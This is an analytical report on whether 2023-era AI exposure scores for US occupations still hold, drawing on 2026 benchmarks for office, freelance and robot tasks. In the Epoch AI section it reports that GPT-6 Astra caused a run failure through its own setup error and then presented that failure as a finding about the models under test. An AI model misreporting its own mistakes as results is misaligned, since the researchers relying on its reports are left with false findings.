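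The starting date matters for a similar reason, since neither 2017 nor November 2022 isolates the effect of AI. A comparison that begins in 2017 includes the growth of office and technical work before ChatGPT. One that begins in November 2022 starts shortly after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and as technology companies were cutting back. Comparing similar firms that did and did not adopt AI would be better, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that firms choose whether to adopt it, often for reasons that also affect their hiring.

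The choice of exposure score seems to matter less than age and period, at least in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with other scores, including those of Felten and colleagues and of Tomlinson and colleagues. Under each score, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13 percent. Hyman and colleagues found that their results for California did not change with the newer Anthropic score by Massenkoff and McCrory.

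These checks cover scores from four of the Bureau's five sources, but none of the studies in the table uses the Bureau's new categories. Applied to the same payroll records, the categories would probably show a similar gap for young workers, since they draw on the same scores. They would not make it easier to separate the effects of AI from those of education, interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom. To do that, researchers need to know which employers use AI and what they use it for.

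## How current AI performs on work tasks, compared with the 2023 scores

Many of the exposure scores are older than the AI tools people now use at work. BLS notes that its theoretical sources assume AI no more capable than in mid-2023, and that most of its sources cover language but not image or video generation. If AI has since improved about equally in every kind of work, the BLS categories still rank occupations correctly, though they don't show how much exposure has risen. Uneven improvement would mean that some occupations are now in the wrong category.

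### What the 2023 ratings assumed

The LLM that raters had in mind in 2023 could take in only a few pages of text and had no recent information. Eisfeldt and colleagues also gave no credit for image tools.

The invented clinic office assistant shows how quickly such assumptions go out of date. In 2023, chatbots needed added software to do four of the assistant's ten tasks, including looking up current fees and reading scanned forms. Current chatbots have most of these functions built in. A rater today would probably mark all four tasks as directly exposed, which would raise the assistant's score on the narrowest version from 0.30 to 0.70.

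AI systems can also operate other programs. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can fill in online forms and update customer records. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored 72.6 percent and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took roughly 75 minutes. In the 2023 scores, tasks that need added software received half weight because of the cost of building that software. This is harder to justify if a general-purpose agent can use the programs an office already has.

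### Tests on professional tasks

GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals supplied tasks based on their own work. Others in the same occupation then compared the AI's result with a human's, without knowing which was which.

Mercor, a company that hires experts to train and test AI, has extended GDPval with new tasks. Its leaderboard shows how five models from 2026 score on both sets:

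| Model | Original tasks | Mercor's extended set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 78.6% | 65.3% | −13.3 |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 85.6% | 62.9% | −22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 86.0% | 61.8% | −24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84.5% | 58.9% | −25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 85.2% | 57.8% | −27.4 |

Fable 5 has the lowest score on the original tasks and the highest on the extended set. The five scores fell by uneven amounts, which suggests that some models had become too closely fitted to the original, public tasks. If the new tasks were only harder, the drops should have been more similar. The extended-set scores are therefore probably the better guide to work that a model has not seen before.

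A GDPval task comes with written instructions and the necessary files, and ends with a finished product. In a real job, a person often has to find out what the client wants, and may have to start again when the client changes their mind. OpenAI also chose occupations whose work is mostly digital, so the test provides little evidence about jobs in the Bureau's low category.

AI scores much lower on paid freelance projects. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human evaluators judge an AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its projects cover fields including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The Decoder reports that the 240 projects were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. The best result rose from 2.5 percent to 16.1 percent in eight months.

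Fable 5 achieved that 16.1 percent success rate on the freelance projects, but it scored 65.3 percent on Mercor's tasks. Since the model was the same, the gap must come from the projects and how people graded them. Many of the freelance projects involve design, 3D models or video, for which the 2023 scores gave AI little or no credit. The low success rate suggests that leaving out such work distorted the Bureau's categories less than it might seem, at least up to mid-2026.

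Test designers also choose how hard to make a test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that the creators of another test, APEX-Agents, used LLMs to make tasks for bankers, consultants and lawyers harder. It says it is unclear how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that choosing tasks by occupation or share of GDP is a mistake if the aim is to track the best models. It tests models in 11 specialized fields, including chip design and quantitative trading, and the best model scores 12 percent. Choosing specialized fields makes sense for tracking AI progress, but the result is a poor estimate of exposure in the average job.

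### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has also tested whether AI could do its own staff's jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to human employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of those standards on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

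They stress that 65 percent is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results if an employee had submitted them. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as a finding about the models it was testing. When asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 crammed in so much information that the point was hard to see.

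Newer models did no better by the strictest measure. Hong's November study, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of standard benchmarks.

No model passed any task, but Epoch had removed a chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Staff now partly automate that work. Dropping tasks once AI can do them makes AI look less capable than it is across the whole job. The sample is also small and comes from one research organization, so it provides little evidence about how AI performs on the work of nurses or payroll clerks.

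Epoch's test measures whether AI can finish a task without help, while the 2023 ratings estimate whether it could halve the time a worker needs. Suppose an analyst normally spends four hours on a report. AI produces a flawed draft in ten minutes, and the analyst takes an hour and a half to check and repair it. The draft fails Epoch's test, but the task counts as exposed because the total time is less than two hours. An occupation can therefore have very high exposure even if AI cannot do any of its main tasks alone.

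### Robots and physical work

Many occupations in the Bureau's low category depend on physical work, so the most relevant test for them is whether AI can control a robot. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general-purpose LLMs operated a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new room with a different layout.

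GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts at robot tasks, Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to its goal. But together the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry to stay in the washing machine.

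The test leaves out most of what makes physical work hard. A simulated robot cannot injure a hotel guest or wear out a motor, and it does one short task at a time instead of working an eight-hour shift. Tests on real robots also show fast progress from low success rates. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The model succeeded 41.2 percent of the time, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

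Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. LLMs now hold the top two places, ahead of systems built specifically to control robots. Playground, which evaluates robot models for developers, cautions that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

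Even an 80 percent success rate is too low for many jobs. If cleaning a room took five steps and a robot had an 80 percent chance of completing each, it would finish the room without a mistake only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). The Bureau's low rating for housekeepers still looks right in late 2026, although its sources did not test robots. A low rating is less certain for work such as fitting parts on a production line, where the same robots do much better.

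### Scoring occupations again as AI advances

Tests like these cover too few tasks to rank 831 occupations. An alternative is to rate every occupation again for successive generations of AI. Dominski and Lee (2025) did this for 513 occupations in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*. They described five stages of AI to two LLMs, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each O\*NET task, they had the LLM reason about the task's parts, estimate what percentage of the task AI could do at that stage, and give its confidence in the estimate. They then averaged the estimates for each occupation, weighting the more relevant tasks more heavily.

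| Stage | AI assumed | Starting date | Average score, GPT-4o | Average score, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine learning before ChatGPT | – | 24.6 | 30.6 |
| 2 | Early LLMs | December 2022 | 33.5 | 41.9 |
| 3 | LLMs that also handle images and other media | October 2023 | 48.1 | 56.0 |
| 4 | LLMs that reason step by step | December 2024 | 63.7 | 70.7 |
| 5 | Agents that complete whole tasks alone | None given | 81.1 | 84.1 |

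The Bureau's mid-2023 cutoff falls in stage 2. By GPT-4o's estimates, average exposure nearly doubled from stage 2 to stage 4, and the Bureau's categories do not reflect this increase.

Writers and authors gained most between stages 1 and 3, by 42 points with GPT-4o and 44 with Claude. Journalists, interpreters and translators, editors, and court reporters also had large gains. Graphic designers rose by 36 and 41 points. The smallest gains were mostly in manual jobs, such as locksmiths and housekeepers, which both rose by 8 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Claude. With Claude, data entry keyers and bookkeeping clerks were also among the smallest gainers, at about 15 points each. Earlier machine learning could probably already do much of their work, leaving less for LLMs to add.

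These scores are estimates of what AI could do, not measurements. The same LLMs rated every stage from written descriptions, and each stage described more capable AI than the last, so some increase was almost guaranteed. The stage 5 figures are particularly doubtful, since Dominski and Lee meant them as a forward-looking estimate and real agents still fail all of Epoch's tasks. Some occupations' scores fell between stages 1 and 2, by as much as 11 points in Claude's ratings. AI did not get worse at those jobs in 2022, so either the ratings contain errors of that size, or the LLMs sometimes assumed that a chatbot replaced older tools instead of adding to them.

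Scores for the same occupation can also move in opposite directions in different studies. Court reporters have one of the largest increases here, but their score is far lower in the 2026 index by Mouchel and colleagues than in the original Eloundou ratings. Neither result alone is a good reason to change their category.

### When exposure rises but ranks stay the same

The Bureau uses percentile ranks, so it matters whether AI has improved evenly. The table shows invented scores for four occupations, with ranks in parentheses. The average score rises from 0.375 to 0.575 in both scenarios.

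| Occupation | 2023 | After even improvement | After uneven improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 0.60 (0.75) | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.65 (0.25) |
| Customer service representatives | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.70 (0.50) | 0.80 (0.75) |
| Graphic designers | 0.35 (0.25) | 0.55 (0.25) | 0.75 (0.50) |
| Housekeepers | 0.05 (0) | 0.25 (0) | 0.10 (0) |

If AI improves evenly, every occupation's score rises by 0.20 and all four ranks stay the same. Unequal gains can also leave the ranks unchanged. If AI closed half the gap between each score and 1, the housekeepers' score would rise from 0.05 to 0.525, but they would still rank last. A table of relative categories would label them "low" even though AI could help with about half of their work.

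Suppose improvement is uneven, and software agents become able to issue refunds while image tools become able to produce usable designs. Customer service representatives and graphic designers would then overtake translators, who would fall from first place to third even though their score had risen. If robots then raised the score for housekeepers from 0.10 to 0.70, translators would fall to last place with no change in their own score.

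Dominski and Lee's results are closer to even improvement, at least for the step from early LLMs to ones that handle images. The correlation between two sets of scores can be worked out from how much each set varies and how much the changes vary. GPT-4o's scores have a standard deviation of 11.40 at stage 2 and 11.87 at stage 3, and the changes have one of 2.81:

(11.40² + 11.87² − 2.81²) ÷ (2 × 11.40 × 11.87) = 0.97

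A correlation of 0.97 means the order of occupations hardly changed overall. The correlation between stages 1 and 3 is 0.85, so LLMs changed the order more than image tools did. Exposure for customer service representatives, a typical case in the later stages, rose from around 50 percent at stage 2 to above 80 percent at stage 4. The average occupation gained about as much, so their position probably changed little.

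A few occupations could still have moved far relative to the others. Between stages 2 and 3, the average gain was 14.6 points, but the largest was 26.9. An occupation that started in the middle and gained 26.9 points would end up about one standard deviation above the average, near the 85th percentile if the scores followed a bell curve.

Tests of actual models suggest that progress is more uneven than these estimates imply. The robot results improved quickly for some movements and hardly at all for laundry. Even within computer work, the leading model depends on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, a record at the time, but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Whether mathematicians or programmers rank as more exposed could therefore depend on which model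 a rater has in mind.

On this evidence, the broad division in the 2023 scores between office work and manual work still holds. The ranking of occupations within office and creative work is less reliable, especially for those that depend on images, such as graphic design. Usage records only partly correct this, because the Copilot data date from 2024 and Anthropic's score leaves out tasks that the 2023 ratings marked as unexposed.

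The Bureau's projections do not have quite the same gap, because BLS staff considered image generation and agents when preparing them. The projections and the exposure categories therefore reflect different assumptions about what AI can do. A design occupation could have only moderate exposure and a weak projection without contradiction, because the projection may account for image generators, which most of the exposure scores leave out.
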